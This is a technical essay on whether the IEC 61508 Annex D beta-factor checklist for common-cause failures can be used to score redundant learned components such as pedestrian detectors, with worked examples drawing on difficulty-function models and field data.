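# Whether Hardware Separation and Diversity Scoring Transfers to Learned Components

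## Common-cause failure, the hardware checklist and learned components

Redundancy means providing a safety function more than once, so that the function survives the loss of one copy. Railway signalling and fire protection in nuclear plants both rely on it (Govardhan Rao, 2026). Each copy is a *channel*, one of two or more parallel paths that can each perform the function. On a chemical reactor, for example, two pressure sensors might each feed their own controller, with either controller able to close the inlet valve by itself.

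The arrangement helps only as far as the channels fail at different times. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause. In a redundant system, it is likely to be the largest part of the remaining risk, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a committee draft of Part 6 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers rarely have enough failures on record to measure how often common-cause failures will happen, so they estimate the rate by scoring the design against a list of defences, such as separate cabinets, different technologies and different designers. One widely used list is Annex D of Part 6.

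The committee wrote Annex D for relays, circuit boards and processors. Many channels now also contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Two of these networks can run in separate cabinets on separate power supplies and still miss the same pedestrian, because both received the same difficult image.

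### Why joint failure is more likely than the product

Suppose that each of two channels fails on one demand in a thousand. It is tempting to multiply and conclude that both fail on one demand in a million. The rule for joint probability is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

and the second factor equals one in a thousand only if the first failure carries no information about the second. Now put both channels in one cabinet with one cooling fan, and let 2% of each channel's failures come from the fan stopping. On those occasions both channels overheat. That alone makes both fail on one demand in 50,000, twenty times the product. The unrelated coincidences add a little under one in a million, for a total of about 21 in a million.

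IEC builds the same split into its reliability formulas. For two channels of which one is enough, the first published edition, IEC (2000), gives the rate of dangerous failure per hour as

PFH = 2 × [(1 − β_D) λ_DD + (1 − β) λ_DU]² × t_CE + β_D λ_DD + β λ_DU

Here λ_DU is the rate of dangerous failures that a channel's self-tests miss, and λ_DD is the rate of those they detect. β is the share of undetected failures that disable both channels, β_D is the same share for detected failures, and t_CE is the average time a failed channel is out of action. The squared term is a product that covers the case where one channel fails and the other happens to fail before anyone repairs the first. The last two terms are not squared because a single event can disable both channels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the 2010 formula for two channels, which has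 the same structure of a product term plus separate beta terms.

The unsquared terms dominate even when β is small. In one of IEC's tabulated cases, each channel has a total failure rate of one per million hours, half of it dangerous, with no self-tests and a full manual test every month. A single channel then fails dangerously at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If two such channels failed independently, the pair's rate would be about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, some 2,700 times lower. With β at 2%, the tabulated rate is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, only fifty times lower than for one channel, and the common-cause term is more than fifty times as large as the product term. The improvement over one channel falls to tenfold at a β of 10% and fivefold at 20%.

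Adding a second channel cannot cut the failure rate by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable each channel is, where β is the overall share of failures that affect both. The benefit of a second channel therefore depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure.

### The vocabulary

The share just described is the *beta factor*, the fraction of one channel's failures that also disable the other channels. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) split the failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a dependent part, βλ. In the cabinet with one fan, β is 2%.

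The *coupling factor* is what allows one cause to affect several channels, such as a shared location, design, supplier or input. If two controllers share a cabinet and its fan stops, the fan's failure is the root cause and the shared cabinet is the coupling factor. An engineer can address either one, by fitting a better fan or by moving one controller to another room. Most of the separation and diversity defences in Annex D address the coupling factor rather than the root cause.

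A *random hardware failure* comes from physical degradation, occurs at an unpredictable time and has a measurable rate. For example, a solder joint may crack after years of vibration. Nobody knows when a particular joint will fail, but a manufacturer with thousands in service can say how many fail each year.

A *systematic failure* comes from a flaw in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. If a plant needs a valve to close in one second but the specification allows two, every valve built to that specification will close too late whenever the plant needs the faster closure. Replacing the valve with an identical one does not fix the problem.

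A *learned channel*, one whose output depends on a learned component, can fail in both ways. The processor that runs the network ages like any other, but the network's weights, the numbers set during training, do not wear out. If a detector's training images contained almost no people in wheelchairs, it may miss them whether it is new or years old, and a second detector trained on the same images may well miss them too.

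A *coincident failure* occurs when two channels both give an unsafe output on the same input, whatever the reason. The term is broader than common-cause failure. Two detectors might miss the same pedestrian because glare blinded both cameras, or because glare blinded one camera and the other detector's network had never learned to recognise a person carrying a large box. The pedestrian is in the same danger in both cases, but only the first has a shared cause.

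### How Annex D produces a number

A scorer applies the annex separately to the sensors, the logic system (the controllers) and the actuators, because these operate in different surroundings and are tested differently. A sensor with its own programmable electronics counts as part of the logic system if it is in the same building or vehicle as the main controller. A camera with a built-in processor, mounted in a car, would therefore be scored as part of the logic system.

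The scorer then answers 39 yes-or-no questions in eight categories, from separation and diversity through training and procedures to environmental testing. Under the IEC method, a yes earns the question's full points and a no earns none. The items below matter most for learned channels. Their point values come from the 1997 draft and are the same in the published 2000 edition.

| Defence | X | Y | Total |
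|---|---|---|---|
| Signal cables follow separate routes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Channels sit on separate circuit boards | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Channels sit in separate cabinets | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Channels use different electrical technologies (for example, electronics and relays) | 7 | – | 7 |
| Different designers, with no communication between them | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Staggered maintenance, with self-tests run between one channel and the next | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
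| Environmental testing to recognised standards (temperature, vibration, shock, humidity, electromagnetic interference) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sensors only: different physical principles (for example, pressure and temperature) | 7.5 | – | 7.5 |

The three separation items make 10 points together. They are cumulative: channels in separate cabinets collect the points for separate boards as well.

The two columns exist because of self-tests. Common causes often make the channels fail one after another. In the fan example, IEC points out that the second controller may fail tens of minutes after the first, because the two warm at different rates and tolerate different temperatures. A controller that checks itself every few seconds, or checks its neighbour's outputs, can shut the plant down in the interval. A defence that lengthens the interval is therefore worth more with frequent self-tests, and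 its points go mainly into column X. Using different technologies is the clearest case, with all 7 points in X. Points for a defence whose value does not depend on self-tests go into column Y. For example, considering common causes in design reviews earns 3 points, all in Y.

Another quantity, Z, measures how good the self-tests are. For a logic system whose tests repeat at intervals of less than a minute, Z is 2 if the tests catch at least 99% of faults, 1.5 at 90% and 1 at 60%. With intervals of one to five minutes, the values drop to 1, 0.5 and 0. Beyond five minutes, Z is always 0. Sensors and actuators qualify for the full values if their tests repeat within two hours.

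In the basic case, IEC allows a non-zero Z only if detecting a fault triggers an automatic shutdown before the second channel can fail. A system that keeps running after the first fault can still qualify, but only under further conditions, such as being able to locate the fault and reach a safe state after a second fault.

Two sums follow:

S = X + Y

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y

The scorer looks up S to find β, which applies to failures that the self-tests miss, and S_D to find β_D, which applies to failures that they detect. The draft gives these bands:

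| Score (S or S_D) | Beta for sensors and actuators | Beta for the logic system |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 10% | 5% |
| From 45 up to 70 | 5% | 2% |
| From 70 up to 120 | 2% | 1% |
| At least 120 | 1% | 0.5% |

The rate of dangerous common-cause failure is λ_DU β + λ_DD β_D, the sum of each beta multiplied by its own failure rate. These are the last two terms of the PFH formula above.

The logic-system points for all 39 questions add up to 112.5, even counting questions that exclude one another, so no logic system can reach the 0.5% band on S alone. It can reach that band only through the multiplication by Z + 1. IEC strongly recommends that every category contribute at least a twentieth of the total, so a design with 80 points should have at least 4 in each. For simplicity, the method assumes that every common-cause failure affects all channels, which is always true when there are only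 two.

### A worked score

One of the draft's examples is a diverse logic system with good diagnostic testing. The committee entered half the maximum score in the categories that concern neither diversity nor self-tests, a shortcut it forbids in real use. The diversity category contributes 14.5 points to X and 3 to Y, which matches the sum of five items: different electrical technologies, hardware self-tests that use a different technology, designers who did not communicate, separate people and methods for commissioning tests, and separate people and times for maintenance. Across all eight categories, X totals 33.5 and Y totals 25.5. The self-tests are fast and catch at least 99% of faults, so Z is 2.

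S = 33.5 + 25.5 = 59, which gives β = 2%

S_D = 33.5 × (2 + 1) + 25.5 = 126, which gives β_D = 0.5%

If the self-tests catch exactly 99% of dangerous failures, the two betas combine to 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or a little over 0.5% of one channel's dangerous failure rate. Without the self-tests, S_D falls to 59 and β_D rises to 2%. Fast self-tests cut β_D to a quarter of that value in this design because they catch the first failure before another channel fails.

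Without the 7 points for different electrical technologies, X in this example drops to 26.5. S is then 52, which keeps β at 2%, but S_D falls to 105, which doubles β_D to 1%. Removing instead the example's 10 points for environmental testing (half of the 20 available) gives an S of 49 and an S_D of 106, with the same β and β_D. Removing both sets of points lowers S to 42, which raises β to 5%. Because the bands are steps, a disputed item can leave the result unchanged or change it by a factor of two or more, depending on how close the total is to a boundary. Deciding whether two neural networks count as "different technologies" may therefore change the result by such a factor.

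### Where the points come from

R. A. Humphreys first presented the scoring system at a reliability conference in 1987, in a paper on assigning a numerical value to the beta factor. Earlier guidance gave ranges for beta and left users to choose within them, so two careful engineers could pick very different values for the same design. Humphreys's method, which others later adapted to software, based the value on recorded features of the system. AEA Technology, a British company with roots in the nuclear industry, refined the approach in its Unified Partial Method, version 3.1 of which dates from 1996. The IEC committee adopted both methods and modified them to give credit for self-tests.

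BETAPLUS is a related method that David J. Smith, a British reliability consultant, developed from the partial-beta approach. The assessor still adds up points for defences and considers how thorough and frequent the self-tests are, but Smith also calibrated the scores against limited field data.

IEC wrote in 1997 that there was "no known data on hardware-related common cause failures available" for calibrating the tables in Annex D, and it repeated this in the published edition. The committee therefore relied on engineering judgement. The tables give 7 points for different technologies and 2 for separate designers. This ratio reflects how experienced engineers judged the relative value of the two defences, and is not based on any experiment or survey of failures.

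The beta-factor model makes the rate of common-cause failure proportional to the rate of random hardware failure. The IEC committee called the justification for any direct relationship "tenuous", but kept the model because the two rates are correlated in practice. It suggested two reasons for the correlation. A system that breaks down more often needs more repairs, and each repair is a chance to introduce the same mistake into every channel. A system with more components also tends to be harder to understand and test.

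Field data later became available for some equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They discussed the failures with operating staff and classified them as independent or dependent. Among 1,120 shutdown valves, they found 279 dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had not caught, 68 of which were part of common-cause events. They proposed a beta of 12% for these valves, compared with 5% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. For gas detectors they proposed 15%, compared with 7%, and for fire dampers 20%, compared with 5%. Across all seven equipment groups, the proposed values range from 11% to 20%, and the old ones from 5% to 7%.

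All the new values exceed 10%, which is the draft annex's highest beta for sensors or actuators and applies to the worst-defended designs. However, Hauge and colleagues counted failures within groups of similar equipment across an installation, not failures of a redundant pair. IEC had also set the upper values of β_D lower than usual because it expected users to follow the rest of the standard too. The installations differed widely as well, with some having no common-cause events for certain equipment and others a great many. Still, the best field evidence here suggests that judgement had been too optimistic, even for hardware that the industry had operated for decades.

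### Which edition the figures belong to

All editions of Part 6 have the same title, so only the year distinguishes them. The points and formulas above appear in both the 1997 draft and the 2000 edition. The bands and the worked score come from the 1997 draft.

Annex D of the second edition, which is now in force, is still a method for the effect of hardware-related common-cause failures (IEC, 2010), but the committee revised the text thoroughly. The contents list includes a figure for a shock model, an alternative method that represents common causes as shocks striking the system (IEC, 2010). At the drafting stage, the committee also proposed correction factors for different voting arrangements, such as two channels out of three, according to SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*. The individual points may also have changed, so an assessor who works to the 2010 edition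 should take the values from its table and treat those given here as first-edition values.

Voting on the third edition ended on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). On its *Standards Development* page, the 61508 Association, a membership body of users, manufacturers and certifiers, says it expects publication in early 2027. The voting draft, IEC (2025), changes the annex. It has separate scoring tables for sensors and for logic, a table for systems with more redundancy than a simple pair, and two new methods for estimating beta, one for redundancy on a single circuit board and one for complex semiconductors. Until the tables are published, we won't know whether the existing items keep their points.

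IEC's list of significant changes to Part 6 contains nothing that extends the checklist to trained models. The new methods go further into hardware, down to the board and the chip, and the title of Annex D in the voting draft still limits it to hardware-related failures. According to IEC, the new Part 1, which sets out the general requirements, treats artificial intelligence as a class of software technology in clarifying its scope.

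Assessors who face two learned channels must therefore rely on the existing items and their own judgement. For example, two pedestrian detectors on separate boards, in separate cabinets, with separately routed cables, collect 30 points under the first-edition table if the system has passed its temperature and vibration tests. That is two-thirds of the 45 points that lift a logic system out of the worst band, before anyone has asked what data the networks were trained on or which pedestrians both would miss. The 30 points may be sound for the processors but worth little for the networks that run on them, which leaves open which of the annex's points a learned channel can earn.

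## Checking first whether channels fail from physical stress or from shared inputs

The main objection to scoring learned channels with Annex D is that many of its defences protect against physical stress, whereas a network with fixed weights fails on inputs it did not learn to handle. Redundant channels usually observe the same scene at the same moment, so such an input tends to reach all of them.

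Ordinary software has the same weakness. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that identical copies of a program offer no protection against a software fault if they receive identical inputs. Putting the computers in separate cabinets would not have prevented either of two such failures. On the Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996, two inertial reference units ran the same software. When a number grew too large for the software to store, the backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same shortly afterwards. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The A330 software had supported more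 than 8.7 million flight cycles without showing the problem.

### What Annex D leaves out

IEC acknowledged this limit. The 1997 draft gives four reasons for restricting the method to hardware:

- The random hardware failure rate, on which the beta-factor model relies, carries no information about how complex the software is.
- Manufacturers generally report common-cause failures only for hardware.
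- The committee did not consider it practicable to model systematic failures, such as software failures.
- Part 3 of the standard, on software, already contains measures meant to reduce software-related common causes to an acceptable level.

IEC also warned users not to treat the result as an overall failure rate that takes software into account.

A learned function is outside the annex's stated scope because it runs as software and its failures are systematic. An assessor who awards two networks the 7 points for different technologies is therefore using the annex beyond that scope, even if the judgement behind the points is sensible.

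The third reason needs qualification. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, argue that systematic failures are as random as hardware failures to someone operating the system. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, but nobody can predict when that input will arrive. The program's failure probability is the total probability, in service, of the inputs on which it fails. So it makes sense to give a learned channel a failure probability, but the randomness comes from the inputs, not from ageing parts.

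### Why independently built channels fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out what this implies for redundancy. Its model centres on θ(x), later called the *difficulty function*, which is the probability that a channel produced by a given development process fails on input x. If a developer trains the same detector a hundred times from different random starting points, and 70 of the resulting detectors miss a particular pedestrian, θ for that image is about 0.7.

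Take two channels that come independently from this process and give both the same input. They both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in service, with E for the average and Var for the variance, gives

P(one channel fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the probability that both channels would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even separate teams that have no contact will usually build channels that fail together more often than this.

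Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither toss influences the other, but seeing one tails makes it more likely that the second condition holds. In the same way, one detector's failure is evidence that the image is hard.

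Experiments with conventional programs, from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's in 1986 to one published in 2026, agree with the model. The 2026 paper, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, reports 429 inputs on which at least two AI-written programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, 115 such inputs would have been expected.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to channels that come from two different development processes, A and B. Each process has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

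P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails together less often than independent channels would. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real application and expected it to be positive in most cases, though a small positive covariance is still better than a large one.

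Both formulas average over all the channels that the processes might have produced, but an assessor has two finished networks. For a particular pair, Littlewood and colleagues give an equation of the same form, in which each θ is either 0 or 1 because a finished program either fails on an input or does not. The joint failure probability is then the probability of receiving an input on which both fail. A pair may fail together much more or much less often than the average pair, so knowing how developers built the two networks does not replace testing them on the same inputs.

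### A worked example

Suppose two pedestrian detectors come from the same process. θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs, perhaps people half hidden by parked cars at dusk, and 0.0001 on the other 99%.

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0051

E[θ]² = 0.000026

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.0025

The two detectors fail together about 96 times as often as independent channels would. Dividing the joint failure probability (0.0025) by that of one channel (0.0051) gives an implied beta of about 0.49, of which chance coincidences contribute only about 0.005. The second detector therefore works in only about half of the cases where the first one fails.

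The worst band in Annex D gives a beta of 5% for a logic system and 10% for sensors. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) likewise puts typical betas for well-designed redundant equipment around 1% to 10%, and uses 50% as its "stressed" scenario. A beta of 0.49 is therefore above the highest value on the hardware checklist, even though each detector alone handles more than 99% of inputs correctly.

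Now suppose the second detector comes from a different process, and its hard 1% falls somewhere else, perhaps on people carrying large objects. Each detector still fails on 0.51% of inputs, but the joint failure probability becomes

2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001² = 0.000001

The figure for the second pair is one in a million, about 26 times lower than the independent figure and 2,500 times lower than the first pair's. If both pairs run on the same hardware, they score the same for boards, cabinets, cables and environmental tests.

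I chose these numbers for simplicity, but difficulty does vary this sharply in practice.

 

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021, *Trivial or impossible*) trained 13 variants of a small image classifier, changing the architecture, training method, random starting point and other settings. All 13 networks were right on the same 48.2% of the 50,000 test photographs and wrong on the same 14.3%. They also measured how much the errors of each pair of networks overlapped, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The variants scored around 0.7. Since each network was wrong on about 31% of images, this implies that when one network gets an image wrong, a second also gets it wrong roughly 79% of the time.

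Eleven deliberately dissimilar models gave a similar split. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that almost every model got right or wrong, the excess overlap fell close to zero for many pairs. This suggests that the agreement came mostly from the images rather than from similarities between the networks. The classifiers are old and far less accurate than a safety function would need, so little can be inferred from the 79% about a modern pedestrian detector, but the finding that some images are harder than others is more general.

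### How the mix of inputs changes beta

The implied beta also depends on how often hard inputs arrive. The table below uses the first pair of detectors and varies only the share of hard inputs.

| Share of hard inputs | One channel fails | Both fail | Implied beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0051 | 0.0025 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.00060 | 0.00025 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 0.00015 | 0.000025 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 0.00010 | 0.0000025 | 2.4% |

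The same vehicle might belong in the bottom row when it drives on open roads by day and in the top row when it drives in a city at dusk. Beta therefore depends on both the channels and how they are used. A value that an assessor measured in one city may be wrong by a factor of twenty somewhere else, even if the networks and hardware are the same.

Measurements on real sensors show a similar shift. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only (laser ranging) detector over the same scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The first three columns of figures below follow from their counts, and the last two from arithmetic on them.

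| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Share of camera misses that LiDAR also misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 28% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 46% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 57% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 76% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 58% |

Much of the rise in the last column occurs because LiDAR misses more objects at long range. But joint misses exceed the figure expected if the sensors failed independently in every distance band, so distance is not the only source of shared difficulty. LiDAR misses 58% of the objects that the camera misses, while the camera misses 78% of those that LiDAR misses, so a single beta cannot describe a pair whose failure rates differ. The miss rates are high partly because the count covers every labelled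 object, including distant ones that may pose no danger.

Retraining also changes beta, because it changes the difficulty function. A developer who updates one network cannot assume the old joint failure figure still holds, even if the new network is more accurate.

### What still transfers

The objection does not apply to the computers, which still fail physically. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky make the same distinction for conventional systems in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, where redundancy protects against a channel's physical failure but not against a design fault that every channel repeats. An assessor can therefore score the boards, cabinets, cables and cooling of two learned channels as Annex D intends. The resulting beta applies only to the hardware failure rate.

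The general model of a root cause and a coupling factor also applies to learned components. In Idaho National Laboratory's *Consideration for CCF Modeling*, the root cause of a software common-cause failure is a defect that several components share, and the coupling comes from copies of the same software encountering the same activation scenario. If two detectors learned from images with almost no wheelchair users, the activation scenario is a wheelchair user crossing the road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which an icy road links two systems. The ice impairs steering and also prevents the brakes from slowing the vehicle quickly enough, so the fail-safe stop may not prevent a collision.

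An analyst looking for coupling factors usually lists what the channels share, such as a supplier, a dataset or a code library. Finding nothing shared is weak evidence that two learned channels fail independently. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, channels that share none of these can still fail together because the same parts of the task are hard for everyone. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) offers this as one explanation for why independent developers make similar mistakes, and recommends basing estimates of failure correlation on experimental data where possible.

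A third reply is that engineers can make the inputs differ, which sometimes works very well. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software in loose synchrony. These systems tolerated 82% of software-caused failures, because many faults appeared only in particular machine states that did not occur on both computers. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Paul Ammann and John Knight reran a failed program on a slightly altered input. The probability of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. By analogy, a small change of viewpoint might help a detector confused by an odd reflection, but is unlikely to help one that never learned to recognise wheelchairs.

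Sensors also measure the same environment. Ashmore and colleagues note that two working air-data sensors on one aircraft are unlikely to give radically different readings, and that adding artificial differences without changing the signal's meaning can be hard. The problem is worse if the inputs have a common origin. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that when AI agents vote on a decision, differences between them do not remove the common failure if they all rely on the same faulty evidence.

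Using different kinds of sensor helps more. In Cao and colleagues' figures, LiDAR found 42% of the objects that the camera missed, but the joint miss rate was still about 1.5 times what independence would predict. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundant sensors by the capabilities and failure conditions they cover, not by their number alone. The Littlewood–Miller formula supports this, because a second channel lowers the joint failure probability by working where the first one fails.

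### Sorting each failure before scoring it

Before awarding any points, an assessor can list the ways each channel might give an unsafe output and attribute each one to the platform, the sensor or the learned function.

1. Would the output have been safe if the computer and its ordinary software had delivered the sensor's data intact and run the network correctly? If so, the failure belongs to the platform.
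2. If not, did the sensor's data show the hazard clearly enough for a careful person to find it? If the data did not, the failure belongs to the sensor. If they did, it belongs to the learned function.

| Postulated failure | Class | What links the channels | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared fan stops and both computers overheat | Platform | Cabinet | Annex D, logic system |
| A shared camera driver freezes the image | Platform | Ordinary software | Software measures in Part 3, with no Annex D points |
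| Vibration loosens both camera mounts | Sensor | Location | Annex D, sensors |
| Low sun washes out both images | Sensor | Scene and viewing direction | Joint tests across the expected conditions |
| Both detectors miss a clearly visible wheelchair user | Learned function | Scene, and perhaps training data | Joint tests on the same inputs |

The sensor class needs two methods because physical damage and difficult surroundings cause failures in different ways. Vibration testing is a sensible defence against hardware faults such as a loose mount. Low sun, however, can blind a camera in perfect condition, and the chance that it blinds two cameras depends on where the vehicle drives and which way they point.

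Some failures fit more than one class. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes "synergistic" faults, in which an outside disturbance combines with internal wear or a sensor that has drifted out of position. A slightly misaligned LiDAR, for example, might work well until heavy rain adds clutter. Recording such a case under both classes is safest, so that a defence against misalignment is not assumed to protect against rain as well. No single defence covers a coincident failure with two separate causes, such as glare in one camera and an object unfamiliar to the other detector, but it still counts as a failure in joint tests.

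Failures of the golf cart that Bloomfield and colleagues used as a test vehicle show how to apply the questions. In the laboratory, they placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart. The detector often classified the whole panel as a bed, apparently because of the white space around the car. A person would have recognised the car, so this failure belongs to the learned function. In another test, the LiDAR failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, or measured its distance poorly. This looks like a sensor failure, but the team's analysis of the LiDAR log indicated that the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did, so part of the fault may have been in the later processing. The cause remained unresolved, and an assessor should leave such an entry unscored until someone has traced it.

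After sorting, the assessor has results in different units. Annex D gives a beta that multiplies a hardware failure rate per hour, while joint tests give a failure probability per input. To add them, the assessor must estimate how many relevant inputs arrive each hour. Suppose a vehicle must brake for one pedestrian an hour, and each such meeting counts as one input. The better pair of detectors in the worked example then fails together about once in a million hours. The redundant hardware from IEC's tabulated case, with a beta of 2%, fails at 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a hundred times less often, so even a perfect hardware score would reduce the total by only about 1%. For the pair that shares its hard inputs, the learned function fails 250,000 times as often as the hardware, and improving the hardware would not noticeably reduce the total.

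## Scoring separation: from separate cabinets to separate inputs

The 10 points that the hardware checklist gives for separate cables, boards and cabinets apply to the platform. For the learned function, separation depends on whether the two networks' input data differ, and by how much.

### What distance protects against

Fire, flooding, electromagnetic interference and power faults damage equipment that is nearby or on the same power supply. If two channels are in separate rooms with separate power supplies, such an event will often disable only one of them.

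Nuclear field data suggest this protection is valuable. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures at US plants by cause. Its environmental group includes fire and smoke, interference, impact, vibration and abnormal temperature, and some causes that distance may not protect against, such as debris in a fluid. When motor-driven pumps fail to start, the estimated probability that two fail together is 3.5% for environmental causes and 1.1% for all causes combined.

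The separation questions in Smith's BETAPLUS method also concern location. Appendix 10 of *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, gives separate circuit boards up to 85 points in one column and 55 in the other, separate racks up to 90 and 60, and separate rooms or buildings up to 95 and 65. None of these questions mentions the data the channels receive.

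Separate computers can also protect a network's stored weights. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues imitated memory corruption by putting random values into the weights of object detectors in a simulated car. A single corrupted detector affected the collision rate in up to 90% of the scenarios. Three detectors with majority voting could tolerate the corruption of one. Separate computers make it more likely that such damage stays in one detector, so the points for separation are justified for this kind of failure.

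However, Wen and colleagues gave every detector the same sensor data and assumed the data were correct. Their experiment is therefore evidence that redundancy helps against damaged weights, but it did not test whether a second input helps with a difficult scene.

Undamaged copies of one network fail together on the same image wherever they run, just as the identical programs on the Ariane 5 did, so their beta for the learned function is essentially 1. Using two different networks can lower beta, but that reduction comes from the difference between the networks. The score for the learned function should therefore give no points for separate boards.

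### Replacing location with input similarity

The closest existing proposal for a replacement comes from work on nuclear software, in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (2022). Shorthill, Bao and colleagues adapted Humphreys's scoring table and changed its "Separation" item to "Input Similarity". They reasoned that physical separation affects software failure only if it changes the conditions in which the software operates. For example, two controllers in different rooms may read different sensors, and one reading may trigger a defect that the other does not.

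In Humphreys's table, more points mean a worse defence, the reverse of Annex D. The assessor grades eight items from A (poor) to E (well defended), adds up the points and divides by a constant to get beta. Shorthill and colleagues kept this procedure but changed the weights, because they expected identical programs to fail together far more often than hardware does. The hardware table gives betas from 0.001 to 0.3, and the software table gives betas from 0.001 to 0.999.

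Input Similarity accounts for 24% of the worst possible software score, compared with 16% for Separation in the hardware table. The share for redundancy and diversity rises from 12% to 24%. Shorthill and colleagues set these weights by judgement, with little software failure data to work from. An earlier version in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the same weights under the old name "Separation" and describes the changes as a preliminary solution.

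To grade Input Similarity, the assessor calculates an input ratio, R, from the number of components, m, and the number of input sources, s:

R = (s − 1)/m if s = 1

R = s/m if s > 1

The first line makes R zero whenever all components share one source. R reaches 1 when there are as many sources as components.

The assessor then combines R with the diversity of the input signals, such as analogue and digital versions of a reading. The scoring guide has separate columns for R and input diversity, and a mark in each must apply, so the diversity columns are not alternatives to R. The table below lists the combinations, using the corrected limits in Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*.

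| Input ratio R | Diversity of input signals | Grade | Points | Added to beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | A | 23,976 | 0.240 |
| Above 0, up to 0.5 | Any | A+ | 10,112 | 0.101 |
| Above 0.5, below 1 | None | B | 4,265 | 0.043 |
| Above 0.5, below 1 | Partial or complete | C | 759 | 0.008 |
| 1 or more | None or partial | D | 135 | 0.001 |
| 1 or more | Complete | E | 24 | 0.0002 |

The correction matters at exactly R = 0.5. Shorthill and colleagues' guide puts that value in the B or C band, but their worked case gives it an A+.

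### The reactor-trip case

The worked example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It has four divisions, each with its own sensors and two processors that compare the readings with safety limits. All eight processors run the same software, so m is 8 and s is 4. R is therefore 0.5, and the grade is A+.

| Item | Worst hardware score | Worst software score | Reactor-trip hardware | Reactor-trip software |
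|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 1,800 | 23,976 | 212 (B+) | 23,976 (A) |
| Separation (hardware) or Input Similarity (software) | 2,400 | 23,976 | 8 (E) | 10,112 (A+) |
| Understanding | 1,800 | 7,992 | 1,800 (A) | 7,992 (A) |
| Analysis | 1,800 | 7,992 | 25 (D) | 45 (D) |
| Man-machine interface | 3,000 | 11,988 | 173 (C) | 379 (C) |
| Safety culture | 1,500 | 6,993 | 5 (E) | 7 (E) |
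| Control | 1,800 | 4,995 | 25 (D) | 28 (D) |
| Tests | 1,200 | 11,988 | 69 (C) | 379 (C) |
| Total | 15,300 | 99,900 | 2,317 | 42,918 |
| Divisor | 51,000 | 100,000 | 51,000 | 100,000 |
| Beta | 0.300 | 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.429 |

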